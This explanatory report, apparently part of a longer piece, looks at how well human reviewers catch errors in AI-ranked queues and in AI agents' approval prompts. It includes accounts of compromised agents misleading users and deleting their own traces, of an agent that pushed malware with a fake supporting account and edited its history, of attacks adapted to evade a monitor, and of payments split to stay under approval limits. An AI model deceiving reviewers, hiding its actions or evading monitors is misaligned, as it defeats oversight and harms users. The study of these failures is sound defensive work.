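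The biggest difference from the bank's queue is that a radiologist read every examination. The score decided whether one radiologist or two read it, so a low-scoring cancer still had a chance of being noticed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a separate study, reports that the software version MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If the same held in Sweden and nobody had read the lower-scoring examinations, the programme would have missed about 13 of every 100 cancers it could have found.

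The conditions were also favourable in other ways. Researchers had tested this kind of score on real outcomes. For example, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, applied one to the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later had interval cancers. The readers were radiologists, who had far more training than most of the passport officers. A tumour also can't learn which features lead to a low score and change its appearance, as a fraudster might.

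Screening programmes can also find out what they missed. If a woman receives a clear result and is diagnosed with cancer before her next screening, doctors can check her earlier mammogram for signs of it. A bank may never discover that the alert ranked 5,000th was a fraud. Police have even less feedback about matches they missed, because the guilty person has good reason not to come forward.

The MASAI trial changed both the number of readers and the information they saw, so it can't show which change helped more. Its results are also consistent with the smaller study described earlier, in which readers found fewer of the cancers that an AI system had failed to mark. Radiologists in MASAI may have missed some low-scoring cancers for the same reason but found more than enough extra cancers elsewhere to compensate.

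### Shuffling, hiding scores and sampling

If reviewers give too much weight to rank, the simplest remedy is to shuffle the list. Dror and Wertheim noted that this would be easy to program but thought it premature to recommend, because the ranking might help examiners more than it biases them. In their second experiment, the odds that an examiner would miss the matching print rose by almost half when the list was shuffled. But shuffling also separated the prints from their true scores, so the matching print often appeared beside a misleadingly low score. In the third experiment, shuffling made no significant difference.

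How much shuffling reduces detection depends on whether reviewers finish the list. Suppose 12 of the 15 frauds in the bank's top 200 alerts are in the first 100, and the analyst runs out of time after reading 100. The analyst sees all 12 if the list is ranked, but an average of 7.5 if it is shuffled. Shuffling therefore suits short lists that a reviewer must complete, such as ten fingerprints or eight faces. It can't help reviewers find anything below the cut-off.

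Alternating the results, as Epstein and colleagues did, keeps some benefits of ranking, because the strongest material for each side stays near the top. But someone has to decide which side each item supports, as four raters did for the election pages. Alternation can also mislead when the evidence is lopsided. If 27 of 30 documents suggest that a payment is genuine, alternating the top results would make the case look much closer than it is.

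Hiding the scores but keeping the order would probably achieve little with fingerprints, since Dror and Wertheim found that scores influenced examiners less than position did. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* reports that one police service is considering both hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, but calls for more research first. Without the scores, examiners would lose useful information, because a candidate who scores far above all the others is a better lead than one of ten with nearly equal scores.

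A Swedish-style screening programme could hide the scores from its readers and still use them. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional double reading. The AI could not make the radiologists less attentive during their first reading, because they had not seen its results. However, two people still read every mammogram, so the programme gives up the 44% saving that MASAI achieved.

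Random sampling is the only one of these remedies that shows reviewers any alerts below the cut-off. For the bank, reading 100 extra alerts chosen at random adds 50% to the analyst's workload for a 5% chance of finding a fraud that day. Reading the alerts in places 201 to 300 would probably catch more. The sample is more useful for measuring what the ranking misses. If the bank samples 100 alerts a day for 60 days and the proportions stay the same, it can expect to find about three frauds among the 6,000 alerts. That is enough to show that the ranking is missing some, but too few for a precise estimate.

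Even if the bank found no frauds in those 6,000 alerts, it could not rule out a serious problem. If there were five frauds a day below the cut-off, a sample of that size would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. The bank could learn more from reading fewer alerts if it focused on types of alert where it suspects the ranking is weak, or planted test cases. But it would still need to choose some alerts at random, because a fraudster who has learned how to get a low score may be using a method the bank has not thought of.

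## How often do people stop a harmful action at an approval prompt?

In a large experiment in 2026, people at an approval prompt refused a clearly dangerous request only about one time in seven. They should be in a much better position to prevent harm than people reviewing a bank's fraud queue, where a fraud ranked 5,000th may never reach a person. At an approval prompt, the agent has to wait, and a person sees each request before anything happens.

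Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. They have millions of users and can show a user dozens of approval prompts a day.

### What the prompt shows

Coding agents work largely by running commands, lines of text that tell the computer to start a program or change a file. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in use print the raw command on a single line. Some products show only the question "Allow this action?", while others explain why the command might be risky. Products preview the exact changes mainly for file edits. Technical users can often judge a raw command, but other people usually can't.

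Even an expert may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a program in the language Rust. Compiling the program can also run code from the outside packages it depends on. If one of those packages is malicious, it can read the developer's private login key and change the computer's settings. The prompt is accurate, and the developer may have run the same command safely hundreds of times. The harm comes from what the approved step sets off, whereas in the earlier example of the agent that sent report.csv to an auditor, it came from steps before the one on the prompt.

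Approving a short, routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code the file contains to run. A long command can also be harmless. In another example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. The prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, the part that made the replacement. Accepting that offer would have let the agent use the same command on other files without asking.

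The text of a prompt can itself be falsified, so that a person approves one command and the computer runs another.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports described agents damaging or exposing files, or flaws that could let them do so. User review contributed to 105 of the reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, for example because the user had switched the prompts off, and 31 involved prompts that gave too little information for a proper decision. These figures add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both.

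We can learn little about how well people judge prompts from the 80 cases of automatic approval, because nobody was judging them. The collection also can't show how often review succeeds, since a developer who refuses a bad command has no damage to report. It does show that mistakes at the prompt can cause losses that a later audit can't reverse. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user could recover, 40% caused some permanent loss.

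### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by Anthropic about its coding agent, describes an experiment that measured refusals directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

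Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, so the unsafe approval rate was 86.4%. Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%).

Testers approved 800 commands that auto mode blocked and refused six that it allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow from the totals.

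| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers would have refused about 17 of them if they had caught these as often as the rest. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. A company that adds a human reviewer after an automated check may therefore gain less than the reviewer's overall refusal rate suggests.

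One objection is that the testers had little reason to check carefully, because the code was not theirs and a wrong approval would not have deleted their work or exposed their passwords. Stakes do seem to affect attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents, and 30.8% of the 107 who answered questions about permissions said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

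But the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous, which should have made them more careful than usual. Developers protecting their own systems might still refuse much more often than the testers' 13.6%, but they would have to refuse more than six times as often to match auto mode on these commands.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the product that includes auto mode and announced the experiment along with its decision to make auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't tell whether they were unusually easy for the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous cases, found that auto mode missed a considerably larger share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real use.

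The programmer Simon Willison (2026) also accepts, in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He gives the example of a package whose instructions tell the agent to use a tool to download some files before running the tests, when the tool actually steals data. He can't see how auto mode would catch this, and a person looking at the same command would have the same difficulty.

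Doubts about the classifier affect the 89% more than the 13.6%, since the testers would have approved the same commands however well auto mode did. A more serious problem is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode approved harmless commands in the experiment. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would get the same score as the testers. That probably isn't what happened, because Claude Code's users refuse only about 3% of prompts in ordinary use. But without the testers' refusal rate for harmless prompts, it is hard to say how much of the 13.6% came from recognizing harmful commands.

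### What happens after fifty prompts

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same throughout, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise.

Research on attention would predict this decline, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". By the end, the testers' refusal rate was barely above the 3% rate for all prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused harmless prompts at a similar rate, their decisions late in a session depended little on the prompt's content.

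Some of the decline may come from differences between testers rather than fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people instead of following the same people as they tired. Those who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach fifty. Anthropic could have ruled this out by randomizing when each tester saw the command, but it doesn't say whether it did.

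Figures from ordinary use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. But an approval rate means little unless we know how many requests deserved approval. If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests they are willing to disagree with the agent when a request is about something they understand and care about. But a developer might reject a plan just because they prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger. Plans also differ from permission prompts in both content and frequency, and the figures don't show which difference matters more.

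In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of developers said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

In the survey, 76.6% also said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. If they do, a dangerous command might get more attention than the average prompt. But respondents were describing their own behaviour and may have overstated their care. The testers in Anthropic's experiment might have described themselves the same way.

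Many users skip some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the requests that still reach a person, and the users who find prompts most annoying may no longer see many of them.

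Using standing rules or an automated filter to show fewer prompts could help people concentrate on the rest. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates sessions in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. The simulation can't show how many prompts are too many, because the rate at which attention fades is an assumption, but it does show that removing prompts helps only if the important ones remain. In one simulated attack, an agent split a payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. The attack always succeeded unless the system also limited the total, which always prevented it.

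The clerk in the Northgate case could face the same problem. If the company let its agent pay up to $500 without asking, the agent could send the fraudster the full $18,400 in 37 payments. The clerk wouldn't get tired of prompts, but would also have no chance to refuse the payments.

### Did sessions with human approval cause more harm?

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model scored the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

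Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Developers might keep manual approval for work on live systems, where mistakes are more serious and where Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. Sessions with manual approval could then contain more serious harm even if human review worked better. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, if the least careful developers preferred it.

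The way Anthropic selected the sessions also makes the two percentages hard to compare. Both are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contained serious harm, and the system flagged all 24. If it flagged 381 sessions in total with manual approval and 1,000 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

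Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity. This makes it less likely that the result depends on the company's threshold for serious harm, but a difference in the users' work or in the flagging could affect every level. To find out whether auto mode caused the gap, Anthropic would need to randomly assign users to a mode and count harm across all their sessions.

### When the agent works against its user

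The command in Anthropic's experiment was obviously dangerous. In *Are You Sure?*, Li and colleagues studied a harder situation, in which a compromised agent did work that looked normal but served an attacker. Each of the 303 participants completed three of nine tasks with such an agent. In one task the agent recommended the wrong job candidate. In others it overstated a patient's risk, inflated the price of a competing taxi service or sent personal information to an outsider.

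All participants received some kind of warning. They noticed something wrong 8.6% of the time with a notice at the start, 20.0% with a constant reminder beside the agent's answers, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted their work.

The paper's text describes three balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The tables appear to be right, because their sizes yield the overall noticing rate of 14.1% that the paper reports, while the sizes in the text would yield about 17.8%. The rates also seem to count tasks instead of people, since 8.6% of 183 people is 15.7, which is not a whole number, but 47 of the group's 549 tasks is 8.6%. Another table lists 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having noticed an attack, which makes sense if many of them noticed a problem in only one or two of their three tasks.

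If the groups had 183, 60 and 60 members, they were not balanced, contrary to the text, and the assignment may not have worked as described. With 60 people in each of the smaller groups, the difference between 20.0% and 25.0% could easily be chance. The difference between 8.6% and 25.0% is too large to be chance, although the groups might have differed in other ways.

Noticing a problem is also only one of the steps needed to stop a harmful action. Li and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Someone who answered "unsure" might well have approved the action anyway. With the notice at the start, participants described the problem correctly in only 2.7% of cases. Because the agent was compromised in every task, the study can't show how often people would have been suspicious of an uncompromised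 one.

The interrupting alert worked much better when people could easily check the agent's output. It raised the noticing rate from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches. For travel and email, where checking took more effort, the rate rose only to 15%, from 7.9% and 9.3% respectively. If the 60 people with the alert were split evenly among the sets of tasks, the rates with the alert are based on about 20 people per task, and 15% is three people.

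Even this improvement would be hard to reproduce in a real product. The alert appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, so a product would need a way to detect such output. A reliable detector could block the action without asking anyone. If the detector also flagged harmless output, people would probably start to ignore the alerts, as they do with permission prompts.

Warnings can be reassuring. Participants who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack often reported trusting agents more. One said that the alerts "improved my overall sense of safety". Adding warnings to a company's approval screen could therefore make clerks feel safer and check less.

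Li and colleagues conclude that technical experts are often more susceptible than other people. Experts did spot less in all three groups, but in the group shown the notice at the start, the gap was small enough that it could be chance (6.8% against 9.6%). A safer conclusion is that expertise gave no visible protection. Some participants also had little to spot, because the email agent deleted both the attacker's request and its own reply after sending out personal information. Even a careful person reading the inbox would have found neither.

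### A case where the reviewers held firm

In July 2026, people stopped an AI agent that was trying hard to deceive them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well several models could solve a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the 122 runs took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project as a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if someone in charge of the project accepts it.

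Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to, noticed the hidden malware and posted a warning. Reuters (2026) reports that the agent insisted its code was harmless, then used a second fake account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, to support this claim and press for approval. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look innocent. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone".

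He ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Both confirmed his suspicion. The project's maintainer, who could accept the change, then rejected it "for security reasons".

All four steps needed to stop a harmful action worked here. The evidence was available because the code was public, so Demir didn't have to rely on the agent's description of it. He noticed the malware and understood it. The maintainer refused the change, and the refusal held because the agent didn't have permission to add the code on its own.

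Demir was also in a better position than most people at an approval prompt. He had not given the agent a task he wanted finished, and he had time to run the code before anyone accepted it. But he had no official role in the project and came across the malware by chance. The maintainer might have caught it without him, or might have believed the two fake accounts.

One case can show that review is able to withstand deliberate deception by a capable agent, but not how often it does. One success in one attempt is consistent with any success rate from about 2.5% to 100%. AISI checked the records of all 122 runs and found no evidence of real-world harm, so this success wasn't picked from among many hidden failures. The test conditions were unusual, however, because AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and, by mistake, given some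 of the agents misleading instructions.

AISI says that in several of the cases it examined, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, and there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. So it doesn't treat the outcome as proof that review is enough.

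## What does evidence from outside the system's control add?

Demir caught the hidden malware by running the code himself, so the agent's assurances could not change what he found. Other reviewers have to work out which of their sources they can trust as much. A clerk who doubts the Northgate payment could ask the agent for another summary, read the action log, open the invoice or phone the supplier. Each would provide more information, but not all of it would be independent of the agent.

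### Who collected it, chose it and could alter it?

The clerk can test a piece of evidence by asking who collected it, who chose which part to show, and who could have altered it. If the answer to any of these questions is the agent, the evidence may have the same fault as the summary it is supposed to check.

| Evidence | Who collected it? | Who chose what to show? | Who could alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
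| Second summary by the same model | The model, from the same emails | The model | The model, and anyone who planted instructions in the emails |
| Action log | The software around the agent | Whoever decided which events to record | The log's administrators, and the agent if it can write to the log |
| Call to the number in the original contract | The clerk | The clerk and the person who answers | Someone inside the supplier, or someone who can divert its calls |
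| Invoice opened in the mailbox | The mail system | The clerk | The sender, and the agent if it can edit or delete mail |

Auditors need similar rules because the company they are auditing supplies most of the records. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is an original document. If the company passes on an electronic document from an outsider, the auditor must consider whether the company changed it. Under the standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Likewise, a second summary from the same model might correct a misread digit, but an instruction hidden in an email could mislead the model again.

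The action log is better evidence, but only of what the agent did. It can show that the agent never opened the supplier record, but not who owns the new bank account.

Opening the invoice would reveal the account number that the agent left out. But the fraudster wrote the invoice, so reading it can't show that the account is false. The phone call can expose the false account if the clerk takes the phone number from the original contract, since one printed on the invoice might connect the clerk to the fraudster.

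The clerk therefore has to ask the same questions about a possible attacker. *Approve What, Exactly?* defines independence by what someone who had taken over the agent could reach. It describes two agents that rightly distrusted an email claiming to be from their owner. They then asked whoever was using the owner's chat account to confirm their identity, although that account might also have been compromised.

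### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues measured how much trustworthy evidence helps reviewers. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

In the invoice example, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The file contains raw invoice rows instead of the summary totals the user allowed. The plain screen shows a short description of the request. The second screen adds the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third adds the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent has done, including an entry showing that it selected raw rows.

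The fullest screen shows the same facts as the log but connects them. The text above the buttons reads, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," and adds that the agent would send this file to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries behind the statement. The screen does not label the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the instruction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
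|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with a linked statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell from 66 of 120 with the plain screen to 29 of 120 with the fullest one. Most of this reduction, 27 of the 37, came from adding facts that the agent had not written.

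The benefit of connecting the facts is less certain. Participants approved 39 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the linked statement. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the linked statement reduced the approval rate for unsafe requests by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The interval is wide because only 20 people used each screen, and 12 decisions by the same person provide less information than 12 by different people. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, so they had not committed to a method before seeing the data, and they describe the results as exploratory.

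The linked statement did not visibly help in the most complex cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In these cases, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too short to convey such a chain, and that a diagram might work better.

The fullest screen also took twice as long to use as the plain one. The extra 16.9 seconds per prompt would add up to about 14 minutes over 50 prompts. Participants made only 12 decisions after two practice ones, so the study doesn't show whether they would still read the evidence by the fiftieth decision.

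### Better judgement, or just more refusals?

People approved fewer harmless requests as the screens became fuller, so part of the improvement could have come from greater caution. Signal detection theory can separate caution from the ability to tell harmless and harmful requests apart.

Suppose each request gives the reviewer an impression of how safe it is. Harmless requests look safer on average, but impressions of both kinds vary, following bell curves of the same width. The reviewer approves anything that looks safer than some cut-off. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations:

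d′ = z(legitimate approval rate) − z(unsafe approval rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. A reviewer who cannot tell the two kinds of request apart approves the same share of each and has a d′ of 0. If a reviewer only becomes stricter, they approve fewer of both kinds, but their d′ stays the same.

For the plain screen, the pooled rates give

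d′ = z(0.917) − z(0.550) = 1.383 − 0.126 ≈ 1.26

and for the fullest screen,

d′ = z(0.858) − z(0.242) = 1.073 + 0.701 ≈ 1.77

The two screens in between come to 1.45 and 1.60. If people with the plain screen had simply refused more requests until they approved only 24.2% of the unsafe ones, they would have approved about 71% of the harmless ones. People with the fullest screen approved 85.8% of the harmless ones. They became stricter, but they also appear to have become better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones.

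This comparison is also uncertain. If every decision is treated as independent, the approximate 95% interval for the increase in d′ runs from about zero to 1.1, and allowing for repeated decisions by the same people would widen it. Unsafe approvals fell too much between the plain and fullest screens for chance to be a likely explanation, but it is less certain how much of the fall reflects better judgement.

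If five of 1,000 requests were harmful, as in the earlier payment example, and the same rates held, reviewers with the fullest screen would stop about four of the five instead of two, and would also refuse about 141 harmless requests instead of 83. But the rates probably wouldn't hold, because reviewers who rarely see a violation tend to stop looking for one. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues call for studies with fewer harmful requests.

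### The monitor behind the screen

All the statements in the user study were correct. In a real product, software would have to write them, so Hossain and colleagues built a monitor and tested it separately.

A recorder logs actions, and the monitor uses the log to trace each new file to the files it came from. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor compares the likely result with the user's instruction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or, if the record is too incomplete to decide, unknown. In the invoice example, the monitor also has to check how the agent made the file, because a file of totals also comes from the raw rows.

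The monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and classified six as unknown. It flagged five of 120 harmless actions and classified two as unknown. When the researchers let it block every action it flagged or classified as unknown, the runs in which one agent carried out an unauthorised action fell from 52 to 6 of 120, and those for a second agent fell from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

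No person took part in these tests. If trustworthy records are good enough for software to act on, a company can block clear violations automatically and leave the rest to its reviewers. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the unknown cases with a note of the missing evidence.

Both agents used small models that are far behind current ones, and the attacks followed scripts. Even so, when the attacks were adapted in advance to evade the monitor, it detected 60 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. A more capable agent might find more ways around it.

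### Tying the approval to the action

A reviewer can judge a request correctly and still authorise a different action. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that an approval may cover an earlier version of an action, or that the action may change after a person approves it.

Payment regulators address this problem in online banking with a rule called dynamic linking. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment is tied to both, and changing either one invalidates it.

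*Approve What, Exactly?* extends the idea to every detail of an agent's action. The agent sends its request to a gateway, a program on another computer that the agent can't control. The gateway turns the request into a fixed record of the tool, recipients, amount and other details. It then computes a digest, a short string that changes if any detail of the record does. The user sees a card that the gateway produced from the record, with the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. If the user approves, their phone signs the digest and the gateway carries out the stored record once, so the agent can't substitute another action.

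In simulated attacks that altered or reused an approval, the attacker always succeeded when the approval covered only a session, and never succeeded against this design. The paper also examined ten real platforms for running agents and could test eight of them for the same weakness. On four of those eight, something could change the action after approval.

The card also gives the reviewer a description that the agent did not write. The paper tested this on 15 language models acting as approvers, with no human participants. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. Some harmful requests had the same description as harmless ones, so no approver could have told them apart without the card. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card and none when they saw the description. Placeholder text in the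 test messages, which the card displayed, caused most of these refusals. Without those refusals, the rate would have been 2%.

Payment companies are moving in this direction. Under AP2, a protocol for shopping agents, the agent must obtain signed approvals for the checkout and the payment through a "Trusted Surface".

None of this would protect the Northgate payment on its own. The card would accurately show the new account number, the clerk might approve it, and the gateway would ensure the money went to that account. Binding protects the clerk's decision from later changes but provides no evidence about who owns the account.

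*Approve What, Exactly?* also found that asking for approval on a phone had no measurable benefit over showing the same card on the agent's own computer. But none of its experiments involved tampering with the computer's display.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, attackers misled staff at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, by tampering with a web page, and stole about $1.46 billion. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, according to *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (Deutscher, 2026). Bybit's staff were looking at an ordinary web page rather than an AI agent's summary, but they were in much the same position as a clerk at an approval prompt.

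The exchange Bybit kept money in a wallet that required approval from at least three authorised people. These signers reviewed each transaction on a web page run by another company, Safe, and then signed it with a hardware wallet, a separate device that holds the signing key. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the attackers took over a Safe developer's computer and changed the page's code. The page still worked normally for everyone except Bybit. It showed Bybit's signers a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, but sent their devices a different transaction, which gave the attackers control of the wallet.

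The approval was properly bound to the action, so the wallet carried out the transaction that the three people had signed. But the altered page had shown them a different one. Requiring three signatures didn't help, because all three signers relied on that same page.

The hardware wallet offered evidence outside the web page's control because it received the actual transaction that the signers were about to approve. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he later said that the page had looked correct and that he had not checked the data on the device.

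Checking might not have been enough. Some devices can show only a code that nobody can interpret, which Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) describes as leaving the user "essentially trusting their workstation". Better devices would have shown the transaction's fields, but mostly as long strings of letters and digits. The most important difference was a field that had changed from 0 to 1, which meant the wallet would run someone else's code with the wallet's own powers instead of making a simple transfer. Even a signer who noticed the 1 might have accepted it, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of this type in January.

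A separate display therefore helps only if people can and do read it. In May 2026 a group of wallet developers and security firms launched a standard to make such displays readable. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) presents the standard partly as a response to the Bybit theft. Anyone can contribute a plain description of what a type of transaction does. Independent reviewers check the descriptions, and each wallet's developers decide which sources to trust. The signer must then trust the description and the people who checked it instead of the web page. An attacker who got a false description accepted could deceive signers on their own devices.

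Bybit could also have reduced how much its signers had to read. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that could make only the few types of transfer Bybit needed and could not run outside code. They also suggest a service that checks each transaction against fixed rules. Either could have stopped this transaction even if all three signers had approved it.

Bybit had some warning, because attackers had used the same method in October 2024 to take about $50 million from Radiant Capital, another cryptocurrency business. CertiK reports that manual checks of the page and simulations of the transaction had shown nothing wrong in that case. Bybit also could not rely on recovering its money afterwards. Investigators had recovered or frozen about $40 million of Bybit's loss, less than 3%, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

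### Where outside evidence runs out

Whoever runs a record outside the agent's control can make mistakes or come under attack. An intruder who altered the recorder in Hossain and colleagues' design could mislead both the reviewer and the automatic gate, much as the attackers misled all three of Bybit's signers through one page. Storing the log on a separate system and restricting who can change it make tampering harder, but the company still has to trust the people who run that system.

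An accurate record can also be incomplete. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the record from their monitor, it detected 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. With every unknown case blocked, the agent completed 76.7% of its harmless tasks, compared with 83–88% in the runs with a full record. Real gaps may be harder to spot than these. A log might show that a coding agent compiled a program but not what the program's outside packages did during compilation. In such cases, a reviewer would be wrong to treat a missing entry as proof that nothing happened.

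Some facts have no independent source. If Northgate were a new supplier, the company would have no old account number to compare and no existing contract with a trusted telephone number. A business register could confirm that Northgate exists, but not that it sent the invoice. An agent's reasons are also hard to verify, because the log can show that it chose one supplier over another, but the explanation usually comes from the agent itself.

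The company can sometimes wait until better evidence exists. If it pays a new supplier only after the goods arrive, the delivery shows that someone supplied them, but not that the bank account on the invoice belongs to that supplier.

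## Do citations, explanations and activity records make checking better?

A clerk who has the right document still has to find the sentence that matters. AI systems offer help with this by showing where a claim came from, the reasons for it or the steps the agent took. Suppose the agent tells the clerk that Northgate's contract allows it to change its bank account by email, and gives a link to the contract, which is forty pages long. A more helpful screen might open the contract at the right clause and highlight this sentence:

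> The Supplier may change its bank details by email.

Another version might include the sentence that follows it:

> The Supplier may change its bank details by email. No change takes effect until the Buyer has confirmed it by telephone.

A clerk who has only the link must search the contract or trust the agent's claim. The highlighted sentence takes a few seconds to read, but it is genuine and matches the claim, so even a careful clerk may approve the payment. A clerk who sees both sentences will phone Northgate before approving it.

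### What each display leaves open

| Display | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | The document that is supposed to support a claim | Whether the document does support it |
| Highlighted passage | The words behind the claim | Whether other text changes their meaning |
| Content credential | A file's recorded origin and edits | Whether the contents are true |
| Explanation | Reasons for the claim | Whether the reasons are correct, and whether the system really used them |
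| Activity record | The steps an agent took | Whether it took them correctly, and what it failed to do |

*LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of AI-written legal research reports in Chinese, rates separately whether a cited authority exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it applies to the argument. Northgate's contract exists, and the agent describes the highlighted sentence faithfully, but that sentence alone does not permit the payment. Errors like this are harder to catch than invented sources. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a lawyer can reject an invented case once they find it doesn't exist, but has to read a real one and work out whether it supports the claim.

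By November 2026, a public database listed 2,292 court cases involving AI-fabricated or suspect content, according to *GauntletScore* (2026). In September the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed that a person verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. But a lawyer who checked only that each source was real and each quotation accurate would have approved the highlighted sentence from Northgate's contract.

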